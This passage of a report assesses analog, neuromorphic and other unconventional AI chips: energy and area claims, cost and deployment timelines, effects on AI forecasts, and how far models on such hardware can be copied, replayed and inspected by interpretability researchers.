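The resistive chip was a small prototype, so a product would probably be denser. Even so, the first three designs would need a very large area of silicon. A trillion weights in phase-change memory would take up as much area as 18,000 H100 processors, which measure about 0.0008 square meters each.

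Stacked flash reduces that to about 245 by having one set of converters serve 48 layers of memory, one layer at a time. The supporting circuits still take up about 5 square millimeters, 20 times the area of the memory, so there is room to shrink them. Stacked flash is the best evidence so far that analog memory could hold a very large model.

The prototype is much smaller, though, with about 25 million weights. It sets each cell to one of 16 levels, but errors make its results only about as precise as those from 3- to 4-bit digital weights.

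*Physical Foundation Models* proposes building a single model permanently into an analog device. Giving up most of the device's ability to be reprogrammed could make it denser and more efficient. But the owner would need new hardware to switch to a better model, a serious drawback while models improve so quickly.

### Comparisons that favor the new chip

The choice of GPU for comparison can make a large difference. The SpiNNaker2 keyword test used a GPU from 2017, and the Peking University team compared its chip with an A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Digital chips have improved a lot since then. Elsworth and colleagues report that Ironwood, Google's latest AI processor when they wrote, is 30 times as energy-efficient as the first one the company offered to the public.

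Testing with one user also favors the new chip, and Elsworth and colleagues criticize a popular energy benchmark for testing this way. They note that two ways of measuring the same 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model gave results ranging from about 580 to 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour.

Developers sometimes report only the energy used by the memory array, at the lowest precision it supports. A 2026 paper on a digital in-memory chip has 444 TOPS per watt in its title. Narayanan and colleagues list the same design at 63 TOPS per watt with 8-bit numbers, and note that this excludes the energy needed to reload its weights periodically. Their own figure of 4.2 TOPS per watt also covers only the arrays and their circuits, not a complete computer.

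The systems being compared may also differ in accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues tested their chip on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets with an 11-million-weight network. The chip ran the weight layers, and software did the rest. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 76.6% on the harder CIFAR-100. A fair comparison on CIFAR-100 would use a digital network that had also traded about three points of accuracy for lower energy use.

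Energy estimates can also favor GPUs over new hardware. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* found that real GPUs used 1.5 to 1.9 times as much energy for attention as estimates based on their rated power and ideal speed. It is best to measure the full energy use of both the GPU system and the new one. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) does this for GPU servers by recording the power of the GPU, CPU, memory and whole machine, and by measuring the prompt-reading and answer-writing stages separately.

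A hypothetical chip that uses a thousandth of the energy of a GPU serving one user with 16-bit numbers would have a much smaller advantage over a GPU used more efficiently. Serving 64 users with short conversations would make the GPU about 33 times more efficient, as in the Llama example, and lower precision might make it another three times more efficient. Together, these changes would reduce the new chip's advantage to tenfold. If the AI chip accounts for 58% of the system's energy, as at Google, the new chip would make the whole system only about 2.1 times more efficient.

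### From energy to money

A chip that saves energy lowers the cost of AI by a smaller percentage than it lowers energy use. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If its owner spreads the up-front cost over five years, operating expenses are about 11% of the total. Electricity is only part of those expenses, so even free electricity would lower the cost of AI by less than 11%.

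Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership, so a new chip's price probably matters more than its power use. This is another reason area matters, since a design that needs far more silicon would probably cost more. An efficient chip could still reduce up-front costs somewhat, because it would need less cooling and power equipment. It would be especially valuable to a company that can't get more electricity but wants to run more AI at the same site.

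### A moving baseline

New hardware also has to compete with the falling cost of digital AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering math, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold per year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

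At 13-fold per year, the trend takes ln(G)/ln(13) years to match a one-time G-fold cost saving. The 1,000-fold saving that Unconventional AI hopes to get from oscillators equals about 2.7 years of the trend, a ninefold saving about 10 months, and a 2.5-fold saving about four months.

The trend slows, however. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 75-fold per year when AI first reached a given score, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. At the slower rate, matching a 1,000-fold saving would take about 4.5 years.

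Other methods give very different rates, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold per year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from 3,208 models. By that measure, prices only halved each year, so a 1,000-fold saving would equal about 9.5 years of progress. One likely reason for the gap is that Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. Zhu's result also depends heavily on which benchmarks are used to measure quality.

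These figures are prices, which can fall because of competition as well as efficiency. But energy use can fall just as quickly. Google measured a 33-fold drop in the energy used by a median Gemini prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Some of the reduction may have come from serving more prompts with smaller models.

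A new chip could add to this trend, because most improvements in models would help on any hardware. If a chip really cut costs 1,000-fold and later improvements worked equally well on it, AI would stay about 2.7 years ahead of where it would otherwise be. But some improvements would add less because the chip already provides some of the same benefit. For example, batching does little for an analog array that never fetches its weights, and lower precision does little for cells that already store only 3 or 4 bits.

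An unconventional chip competes most directly with digital chips made in the same year, and digital chips can still improve. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated, with wide uncertainty, that conventional chip technology could eventually become about 200 times more energy-efficient. Google's 30-fold improvement took about seven years, an average of roughly 1.6-fold per year. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 11 years. The physical limit is much further away. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while an H100's multiply-accumulate takes over 300 million times that.

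Memory is improving too, but large gains in one part of it face the same limits as large gains in analog arrays. *Upright DRAM on Logic* proposes standing memory chips on edge on top of the processor, which would shorten the connections and provide much more bandwidth. In the model, this saves only 13% of the energy per token, mostly by letting the processor finish sooner.

Digital hardware is adapting to how people now use AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The first measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, so its faster growth suggests that newer systems are reducing the bottlenecks that analog and neuromorphic chips are meant to avoid.

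### Less energy, or more AI

A tenfold efficiency gain lowers total energy use only if people use less than ten times as much AI. Economists call it the rebound effect when savings encourage people to use more of something. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use because they made steam power worthwhile for many more purposes.

AI use has grown as AI has become cheaper. Niu and colleagues cite Google's report that it processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens per month in May 2026, nearly seven times the figure of about 480 trillion a year earlier. Individual tasks also now use more tokens. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than the price per token fell.

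Developers have also put their savings into larger models. According to Epoch AI (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold per year. Computation became cheaper, but developers bought so much more of it that their spending rose. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

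None of this proves that lower costs caused the growth, since AI also became much more useful. A chip that saved only energy might cause a smaller rebound, because electricity is a small part of the price. If halving operating expenses made AI about 5% cheaper, demand would have to be extremely sensitive to price for the extra use to cancel the energy savings.

Limited electricity could cause a larger rebound. A company that can't get a bigger grid connection would have a strong incentive to use the power it saved to run more chips. As long as demand for AI keeps growing at its current pace, companies will probably use more efficient hardware to run more AI on the same electricity supply rather than to reduce their electricity use.

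## When new hardware could matter, and what forecasts assume

More efficient chips can change how much computing AI companies do only after the chips reach data centers. A digital chip that suits existing factories and software can get there in under two years. Developers have worked on spiking and analog chips for a decade or more, but neither is widely used for large models yet.

### How Google did it in 15 months

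Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) shows how fast a new AI chip can arrive. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's engineers discussed special hardware as early as 2006 but decided against it because the company's data centers had spare capacity that was effectively free.

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need to double its data centers. It then designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months. The chip ran neural networks 15 to 30 times faster, on average, than the GPUs and CPUs in the same data centers.

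The TPU team finished quickly by changing as little as possible. The TPU was an ordinary digital chip, made with the same 28-nanometer generation of technology as the competing GPU. It plugged into existing servers and ran models that Google had already written. It handled only inference, and Google bought GPUs for training. The engineers left out support for skipping zeros because adding it would have taken too long. Google was also a guaranteed customer, since six models made up 95% of its demand for neural-network inference.

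### Yield, wear and software

Analog chips have few of these advantages, and their problems start with manufacturing defects. If 99.9% of the cells in an analog array work, the chance that a column of 512 cells has no faulty ones is 0.999⁵¹², or about 60%. At 99.99%, the chance rises to 95%. Ordinary memory chips can correct a wrong bit, but an analog array outputs only the total for each column, so one stuck cell can distort every result from that column.

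The 2026 article *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* covers chips that combine sensing, memory and computation. It puts fully analog versions at level 4 to 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Roughly, this means the parts work in a laboratory or a realistic test, while at level 9 the whole system works in regular use. The article projects mass commercial use only after 2034 and identifies drift and differences between cells as the main obstacles.

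Wear is another obstacle, especially for training. According to the article, ordinary on-chip memory lasts for more than 10¹⁶ writes, and the newer kinds last for 10⁵ to 10¹². Training Llama 3 on its 15 trillion tokens, with one update every 16 million tokens, would change each weight about a million times. The least durable of the newer memory cells would wear out about a tenth of the way through, but the most durable would easily last.

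Digital neuromorphic chips avoid most of these problems. In *Digital neuromorphic technology*, Furber (2023) says their advantages over analog designs include access to the most advanced manufacturing and consistent behavior. Their difficulty is software. Intel released Lava, a free programming framework, with Loihi 2 because the field needed common tools and benchmarks. Google's TPU could run the company's existing models, but Loihi 2 needed a language model without matrix multiplication, and an oscillator chip would need a completely different kind of model. While researchers redesign models for a new chip, the models that run on GPUs keep improving.

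Volume production then takes a lot of money. Fortune (2026) reported that a modern AI chip can cost more than $500 million to develop before the first unit ships, and that small design errors can cause expensive delays.

### Loihi and Mythic

Intel's Loihi and Mythic's flash-based chips have had much longer histories than the TPU.

| Project | Start | Later milestones | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
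| Google TPU | Project began in 2013 | In data centers by 2015 | In large-scale use |
| Intel Loihi | First chip in 2017 | Loihi 2 in 2021, Hala Point in 2024 | Research only |
| Mythic | Founded in 2012 | M1076 chip in 2021, out of money in 2022 | Advertises products for several markets |
| Unconventional AI | Raised $475 million in 2025 | First test chip by October 2026 | No product |

At first, only selected research partners could use Loihi 2, and only over the internet. AIwire's *Intel Labs Launches Loihi 2-Based ‘Kapoho Point’ Board* (2022) reports that Intel then widened access with an eight-chip development board. When Hala Point arrived in 2024, Intel still expected commercial products only "over the coming years."

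In December 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, proposed spending the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one (Peddie 2026, *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*). That period would end between 2036 and 2041, about two decades after the first Loihi chip.

Mythic nearly failed when it ran out of investors' money before it had any revenue, according to its vice president of engineering, quoted in *Mythic revived* (2023). A $13 million rescue in March 2023 brought the total it had raised to $178 million. In December 2025 it raised another $125 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025). The company now plans data-center systems as well as chips for small devices, according to Peddie's *AI processor start-ups, the money continues to flow in*.

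These histories suggest that a new kind of device takes at least 10 to 15 years to go from an early chip to large-scale use, if it gets there at all. On that rough estimate, which rests on very few cases, today's prototype analog chips would reach data centers in the second half of the 2030s. Demand could shorten that time. Google waited seven years, then moved very quickly once it expected to need twice as many data centers. AI companies now have a much stronger reason to look for efficient hardware than they had when Mythic started.

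Muir and Sheik (2025) are more optimistic. In *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, they acknowledge several false starts but argue that recent advances now promise widespread commercial adoption. That seems plausible well before 2040 for small devices, where spiking chips have their best results.

### The money behind the alternatives

Investment in the alternatives is very small compared with the business they would have to displace. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's revenue for one quarter was $115.8 billion, or about $1.27 billion per day.

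| Investment | Amount | Time Nvidia takes to earn that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Scaling Compute, a British public program | Nearly £100 million (about $130 million) | 2.4 hours |
| Unconventional AI | $475 million | 9 hours |
| MatX, a startup competing with Nvidia | Over $500 million | 9.4 hours |
| All AI-processor startups, by Peddie's count | $28 billion | 22 days |

The MatX figure comes from Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026). The table exaggerates the difference in effort because revenue is not the same as research spending. Chip development costs are a better comparison. One advanced AI chip can cost $500 million to develop, slightly more than Unconventional AI's $475 million, although simpler chips made in older factories cost less. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unconventional AI Raises $475 Million Seed Round at $4.5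 Billion Valuation* adds that the company may eventually raise up to $1 billion.

Hardware developed on a small budget could still have a large effect, because big companies can buy whatever works. For example, Naveen Rao, chief executive of Unconventional AI, sold an earlier chip startup to Intel for more than $400 million.

Public programs can pay for work that investors consider too risky. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wants to make the hardware for training large models more than 1,000 times cheaper. DatacenterDynamics reported an initial budget of £42 million over four years. By October 2024, ARIA was awarding almost £50 million to 12 projects, including £5 million to the chip startup Fractile, according to Tech.eu's *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme* (2024). The projects include better networks, new ways to do the basic computations,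 and simulators that predict the cost and performance of new hardware. ARIA has since committed another £50 million to a laboratory where startups can test their chips on AI workloads.

However, the GPUs that new hardware must beat are also improving. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* page explains that AI hardware improves so quickly that the agency sought a team to keep recalculating the baseline. If the price of computing on GPUs halves every three years, it falls about 2.5-fold during a four-year program. Hardware that was 1,000 times cheaper than GPUs at the start would be only about 400 times cheaper at the end.

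### Can AI shorten the wait?

AI tools already seem to be speeding up chip design. Nellis (2026), in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*, reports that Unconventional AI expected to spend three years on research and need five years to develop a product. Ten months after announcing its funding, it had developed its first test chip and was close to finishing a second. Rao says the work has gone much faster than expected and credits AI tools.

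Established chipmakers also use AI in chip development. SiliconANGLE's *Intel says it's going to lean on Google's Gemini* (2026) describes Intel's plan to automate and accelerate that work. Normal Computing, the startup that built the eight-cell thermodynamic computer, also sells AI design software. Its chief executive told Fortune that more than half of the ten largest semiconductor companies use that software. Another startup, Cognichip, says its software cuts design time from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*.

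These are mostly the companies' own accounts. A test chip in ten months is fast, but Google's team had the TPU running in data centers after 15 months without such tools. Unconventional AI's pace is more impressive because its oscillators are a less familiar design, but a test chip is much less than a finished product.

Faster design also doesn't speed up the other steps. If Unconventional AI's five-year plan meant three years of research followed by two of product development, making the research ten times faster would cut the total to 2.3 years. Making it 100 times faster would save only about three more months. A factory typically needs several months to make an advanced chip, and engineers need more time to measure how far its cells drift. Rao's purchase of NeuReality fits this pattern, because research went faster than planned and the company suddenly needed people who knew how to turn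 a design into a product.

New materials face a similar limit. AI can suggest promising compounds, but manufacturers have to grow them evenly across a whole wafer. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* reports that they can't yet control defects, or how crystals form and line up, well enough over large areas. Living neurons are slower still, since a culture takes about three months to become usable.

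AI-assisted design will also improve the GPUs that new chips have to beat. AI might help newcomers more with software. Nvidia has spent many years building its programming tools, and an AI system that could quickly adapt a model to an unfamiliar chip would remove much of that advantage.

### What forecasts assume about hardware

The best-known forecast to treat hardware explicitly is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cold Takes defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra first estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, combining six comparisons with biology, called anchors. The lowest anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, and the highest is all the computation that evolution did to produce brains.

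Cotra then projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. Transformative AI becomes affordable when

spending × operations per dollar ≥ operations needed.

The median date was 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the chance of transformative AI by 2031 as 10%.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent most of the time estimating how many operations would be needed, a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on their price. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years after 2025, until a dollar bought 10²⁴ operations. The main argument for prices that low was that new technologies such as optical computing might arrive.

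By a rough calculation, the median date in Cotra's forecast, 2052, doesn't depend on neuromorphic, analog or optical computing, though some of the later dates might. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. Even if the chips were free, getting 10²⁴ operations from that much energy, as Cotra's final price assumes, would take about 14,000 times the efficiency of an H100's arithmetic. Conventional chips might improve only about 200-fold, by the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier, so that price probably requires a new kind of hardware. Cotra's price for 2052 requires only about ten times the H100's efficiency, which is well within that estimate.

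Other forecasters expect slower progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts from a 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted the price of computing up to 2050. Epoch AI found that the computing power per dollar of leading GPUs grew by about 26% per year. The table shows how long each trend would take to make computing 1,000 times cheaper.

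| Trend | Years for the price to halve | Years to become 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2.5 | 25 |
| Epoch AI, past GPUs | 3.0 | 30 |
| Superforecasters, median | 4.1 | 41 |
| Superforecasters, slow case | 7.5 | 75 |

A chip that delivered this improvement at once would therefore be decades ahead of the hardware trend, but less than three years ahead of the overall fall in the cost of AI.

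None of these numbers is the probability that another technology will replace GPUs. Tournament forecasters estimated the lowest price on "a widely-used processor," which could be any kind of chip, so their answers combine the chance of a new technology with ordinary progress. Market forecasts predict sales. The consultancy Yole Group expects sales of neuromorphic sensing and computing to grow from $28 million in 2024 to more than $8.3 billion in 2034. Nvidia takes in that much in under a week at its late-2026 pace, so neuromorphic hardware will still be a small part of AI in 2034 even if Yole is right.

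The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a different route in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network in software, and running the result on a computer. Bostrom suggests that researchers might learn some of the brain's principles before they could copy a whole brain, and combine those principles with ordinary AI methods. The result, which Bostrom calls neuromorphic AI, could run on GPUs and would not need a neuromorphic chip. The delays that affect Loihi and Mythic are therefore weak evidence about when it might arrive.

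### If only inference gets cheaper

Cheaper inference is the most likely gain and would probably come first. Analog arrays suit models that have finished training. Developers of digital chips for cheaper inference are already attracting buyers. AMD bought one, Taalas, in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

New hardware would mainly affect who can run advanced AI. *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware* (Stevens, 2026) describes low-power chips that fit into ordinary air-cooled racks, so companies can own their hardware instead of renting it. These companies would still need someone else to train the model.

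Cheaper inference would speed up training a little. Developers often have a model attempt many problems and then train it on the attempts that succeed, and generating all the attempts is inference. If this inference made up 60% of the cost of training and became 100 times cheaper, training would cost 2.5 times less. Training computation is growing fivefold per year, so a 2.5-fold gain equals about seven months of growth.

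### If training gets cheaper

A 1,000-fold cut in the cost of training would equal about 4.3 years of growth at that rate. Such a cut would probably come later than cheap inference, because training requires more precision and far more rewriting of the model's weights. It would advance AI by less than 4.3 years if developers ran short of data or good ideas.

More organizations could then train models that only the richest can afford now. If hardware were the whole cost, a $1 billion training run would cost $1 million, which many universities could pay. But the richest companies could still spend $1 billion and use 1,000 times as much computation as before, so they would probably keep their lead.

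Where the chips are made could matter more than their price. ARIA hopes its program will reduce dependence on leading-edge chip factories. IBM's NorthPole chip offers some support, since it was more energy-efficient than GPUs made with newer processes, at least for inference on a small model. If older factories could make competitive training chips, many more countries could produce their own.

### If a learner needs far less data

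A system that learned as efficiently as a child could have the largest effect, and it might not need new hardware. By Carlsmith's estimate, 13 years of brain activity amounts to 4 × 10²³ operations. A hundred Nvidia B200 chips, running at 40% of their ordinary 8-bit peak, could do that many in 23 days. A university or a small company could afford a run of that size. At the top of Carlsmith's range, finishing in the same time would take 10,000 chips, which would limit the work to large companies and governments.

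The timing would depend on whether the advantage came from a learning rule or from the material itself. A learning rule could spread within months of its discovery, because companies already own GPUs that could run it, but nobody can use trends in chip prices to predict when such a discovery will happen. An advantage that existed only in living tissue would spread much more slowly, because each new culture would have to be grown.

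A better learning rule would lower the cost of entry, but large companies could also use it on far more data and try many more versions. Their lead would last only if the extra computation kept producing better systems. Current evidence that brain-like hardware learns from less data is weak, so a better learning rule is the least likely of the three outcomes to come from the hardware itself.

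## Whether such systems could be copied, replayed and inspected

New hardware could also change how well researchers can examine an AI system. A model on a digital chip is a set of numbers that anyone with access can copy, rerun and inspect. The same is true of models on digital spiking chips, but almost none of this is possible with living neurons. Analog chips fall in between, and how easily a model on one can be copied, rerun and inspected depends largely on whether developers trained it digitally or on the chip itself.

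### What researchers need from the hardware

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behavior by reading and altering its internal weights and signals. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), early work often looked for single neurons that responded to something recognizable, such as a visual pattern. But networks can spread one concept across many neurons, so researchers now often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It represents the model's signals as combinations of a few "features" from a long list. Training the autoencoder requires recordings of these signals from a very large number of runs.

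A recording can show that a signal accompanies a behavior, but not that it causes it. Researchers test for causes with activation patching, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 80% after "The Eiffel Tower is in" and 2% after "The Colosseum is in." A researcher records the signals from the Eiffel Tower run, then repeats the Colosseum run with one component's signal replaced by its recorded value. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 62%, that component's signal has restored (62 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 77%, of the difference.

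Patching each component takes a separate run, so checking just the attention heads in the larger Llama 3 would take 5,120 runs for one pair of prompts. Patching also doesn't show where the model stores a capability, because a component may only pass on a signal from elsewhere. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore intervenes on the weights instead.

Together, these methods require hardware that lets researchers read every weight, record every signal, repeat a run exactly, and change one component while leaving the rest alone. Repetition matters more than it might seem. If noise made the probability of "Paris" vary by about 5 percentage points between runs, reliably detecting a 1-point effect would take about 200 runs with the change and 200 without it. Checking all the attention heads would then take about a million runs. (GPUs can also give slightly different results when they add numbers in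 a different order, but engineers can fix the order.)

| | Read weights | Record signals | Repeat a run | Change one component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital spiking chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analog chip, digitally trained model | Exactly in the original, roughly on the chip | Where converters produce numbers | Roughly | Roughly |
| Analog chip, model trained on it | Roughly | Where converters produce numbers | Roughly | Roughly |
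| Living culture | No | Near electrodes | No | Only groups of cells |

Good access to a system's internals doesn't guarantee understanding. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, described interpretability research as still limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. Different sparse autoencoders can break the same signals into different features, so there may be no single correct set of features to find.

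### Spikes that software can replay

On a digital spiking chip, every weight, potential and spike is a number that software can reproduce. *Brian2Loihi* (Michaelis, Lehr and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that imitates Intel's first Loihi chip on an ordinary computer. The program matched the chip without error for both a single neuron and a network with feedback connections. A researcher could therefore study such a network in software and expect the findings to hold on the chip.

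The match was less exact when the network learned on the chip, because Loihi rounds some weight changes up or down at random. Replaying the learning exactly would require the same random choices. Researchers could still save the weights afterward and study the trained network.

Working out what the spikes mean is harder. Yu, Sun and Goodman (*Beyond Rate Coding*, 2025) tested whether spiking networks can use the timing of spikes as well as their number. They took recordings of spoken digits, already converted to spikes, and removed spikes until each input neuron fired equally often in every recording. A program that only counted spikes could then do no better than guessing, at 5%. A spiking network still identified 23% of the recordings, and 48% when it could also learn how long to delay its spikes.

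An interpretability tool that averaged each neuron's activity over a recording would therefore miss all the information these networks were using. The relative timing of different neurons' spikes seemed to matter most. Shifting all of a neuron's spikes by the same random amount did more damage than shifting each spike separately, even though the uniform shift preserved the gaps between that neuron's own spikes.

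Averages can also hide rare events. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) analyzed a spiking image classifier with 11.2 million weights. For each neuron, it identified the group of neurons in the previous layer whose spikes coincided with that neuron's spikes more often than chance would predict. The neuron usually stayed nearly silent until about 16% of its group fired at once, which happened in roughly the largest 8% of events. Activity reliably indicated the image's category only during these large events.

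These are correlations, and the team has not yet tested whether the groups cause the behavior. That test is fairly simple on a digital chip, because a researcher can silence a group, run the same image again and compare the results.

For very small networks, exact explanations of the output are possible. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) treated each neuron at each time step as a statement that is true if the neuron spikes, which turned the network into a set of logical equations. A solver could then find a set of pixels, none of them unnecessary, that guaranteed the network's output whatever the other pixels were.

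The networks recognized handwritten digits and had at most 128 hidden neurons. The faster of two solvers took between 3 minutes and an hour on average to find one explanation. SHAP, a popular method that doesn't use a network's internal workings, was often quicker, but on average 47% of the pixels it marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden neurons. The logical method never marks such pixels, but its explanations averaged 98 to 437 of the image's 784 pixels, depending on the network. A person can't learn much from a list of 437 pixels.

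Another method, *Causal pieces* (2025), uses only a network's wiring and spike times to work out which inputs contributed to each spike. So far it covers networks without feedback in which each neuron spikes at most once, and it hasn't been extended to networks trained with surrogate gradients. Limits in the methods, not the chip, have kept all of them from explaining a spiking language model.

### When the chip differs from its digital original

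Most proposed analog chips would run models trained digitally. Researchers can study the digital original with all the usual tools, but noise and drift mean the chip runs a slightly different model.

Consider a tiny network that decides whether to refuse a request. A hidden unit compares a sign of danger, a, with a sign of innocence, b:

h = max(0, 3.0·a − 2.9·b).

The score for refusing is 5h, and the score for complying is always 0.3. Let a and b both equal 1, and suppose the hidden unit's two weights are each off by 2%, in opposite directions.

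| | Original | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on danger | 3.0 | 2.94 | 3.06 |
| Weight on innocence | 2.9 | 2.958 | 2.842 |
| Hidden unit, h | 0.1 | 0 | 0.218 |
| Score for refusing | 0.5 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Decision | Refuse | Comply | Refuse |

A 2% error silenced the hidden unit on chip A because its signal was a small difference between two large numbers. A researcher who patched the original would correctly conclude that this unit causes refusals there, but applying that explanation to chip A would give false reassurance.

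Most decisions are less finely balanced than this one, but errors can grow as they pass through a network. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) found that deeper image classifiers were more likely to amplify them. In a language model, even rare errors add up over a long answer. If noise had a 0.5% chance of changing each token, a 200-token answer would come out unchanged only 37% of the time.

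Developers can measure the gap by giving the chip and the original the same text and comparing their probabilities for the next token. Letting each write freely would be less useful, because after one different token they would be continuing different texts. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p·ln(p/q),

where p is the original's probability for each token and q is the chip's. If the original gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, while the chip gives them 45% and 55%, D is 0.045. If the original gives 99% and 1% and the chip gives 90% and 10%, D is higher, at 0.071, but the preferred answer doesn't change. A low average divergence can therefore hide changed decisions.

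It also helps to measure the margin, the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred token and its nearest rival. When Feng and colleagues simulated weight errors in a diffusion language model, the margin fell by at most 0.541. A drop of that size would change the answer wherever the preferred token was less than about 1.7 times as likely as its rival. Developers could use the digital original to find these close decisions and test them on the chip.

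Running the same input repeatedly separates fixed errors from random ones. Averaging 100 runs reduces the random part about tenfold, while errors in the stored weights remain. Engineers can locate those errors by estimating the weights from the outside. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) compares several methods, including sending signals along one row at a time and along all rows but one. These methods can give different values for the same weight because neighboring wires interfere with each other and cells leak.

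With enough measurements, engineers can build a digital twin, a software model of a particular chip. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes one that includes the chip's fixed variations and its random noise. A related model showed that the grouping of terms in a sum could affect the result, an effect that simple noise models leave out.

A digital twin has to match the individual chip, not just chips of that kind. Feng and colleagues' noise model closely reproduced the spread of errors on their chips, with a KL divergence of 0.003, compared with 0.246 for a generic bell curve. That helps predict average accuracy. But the model describes how often errors of each size occur, not which weights they affect, so it couldn't show whether a particular chip had lost a specific safety behavior.

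How easily researchers could read a system's internal signals depends on its design. Feng and colleagues' system is digital between matrix multiplications, so researchers could record and alter the signals there. In the gain-cell attention circuit that Leroux and colleagues designed, the signal stays analog between the two multiplications, so the scores that determine which earlier tokens matter would never be digitized. Interpretability researchers often study those scores, but adding converters to read them would use some of the energy the design saves.

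Test results can also go out of date. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier optical system in which a temperature change of 0.2°C cut accuracy on handwritten digits from a theoretical 99% to 67%. The optical rings in that system are unusually sensitive to heat, but any analog chip may need retesting because of drift.

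### Learning a chip's flaws

A model trained on an analog device may have no exact digital original. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural networks, distinguishes training in software, training on the device, and hybrids of the two. In one hybrid, physics-aware training, the device runs the forward pass and an approximate digital model calculates the corrections. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024) explains that these corrections only have to point in roughly the right direction, so the digital model can train the device without being an accurate copy of it.

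Training a network on a chip adjusts its weights to compensate for that chip's fixed errors. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as an advantage, but it can make the weights less accurate when they are copied to another chip. Suppose a cell on one chip passes 10% too much current and the network needs a weight of 1. Training will set the cell to 0.91, which acts like 1.0. If that setting is copied to a second chip, where the matching cell passes 10% too little current, it will act like 0.82. A digitally trained weight of 1 would act like 0.9 on the second chip, so the copied setting has nearly twice the error.

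Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. Models trained on one physical system and then transferred to others were even more vulnerable to device differences than models trained offline.

Engineers could avoid this by copying each cell's behavior rather than its setting. In the example, they would measure that the first cell acts like 1.0, then set the second to 1.11 to compensate for its lower current. Storing 70 billion weights in arrays of 512 by 512 cells would take about 267,000 arrays, and measuring every array row by row would take 137 million measurements. At a microsecond each, with 100 repetitions to reduce noise, this might take under four hours even if engineers measured only one array at a time. The copy would still be approximate, because cells interfere with each other and may respond differently to large and small signals.

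In theory, a digital computer can reproduce anything a realistic analog machine does. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez et al., 2026) explains that idealized analog computers seem able to compute more than digital ones only if they have unlimited precision and no noise. A computation that has to tolerate small disturbances can do nothing that a digital computer can't. The practical obstacle to copying an analog model is measuring the device accurately enough.

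### A culture that changes while it is studied

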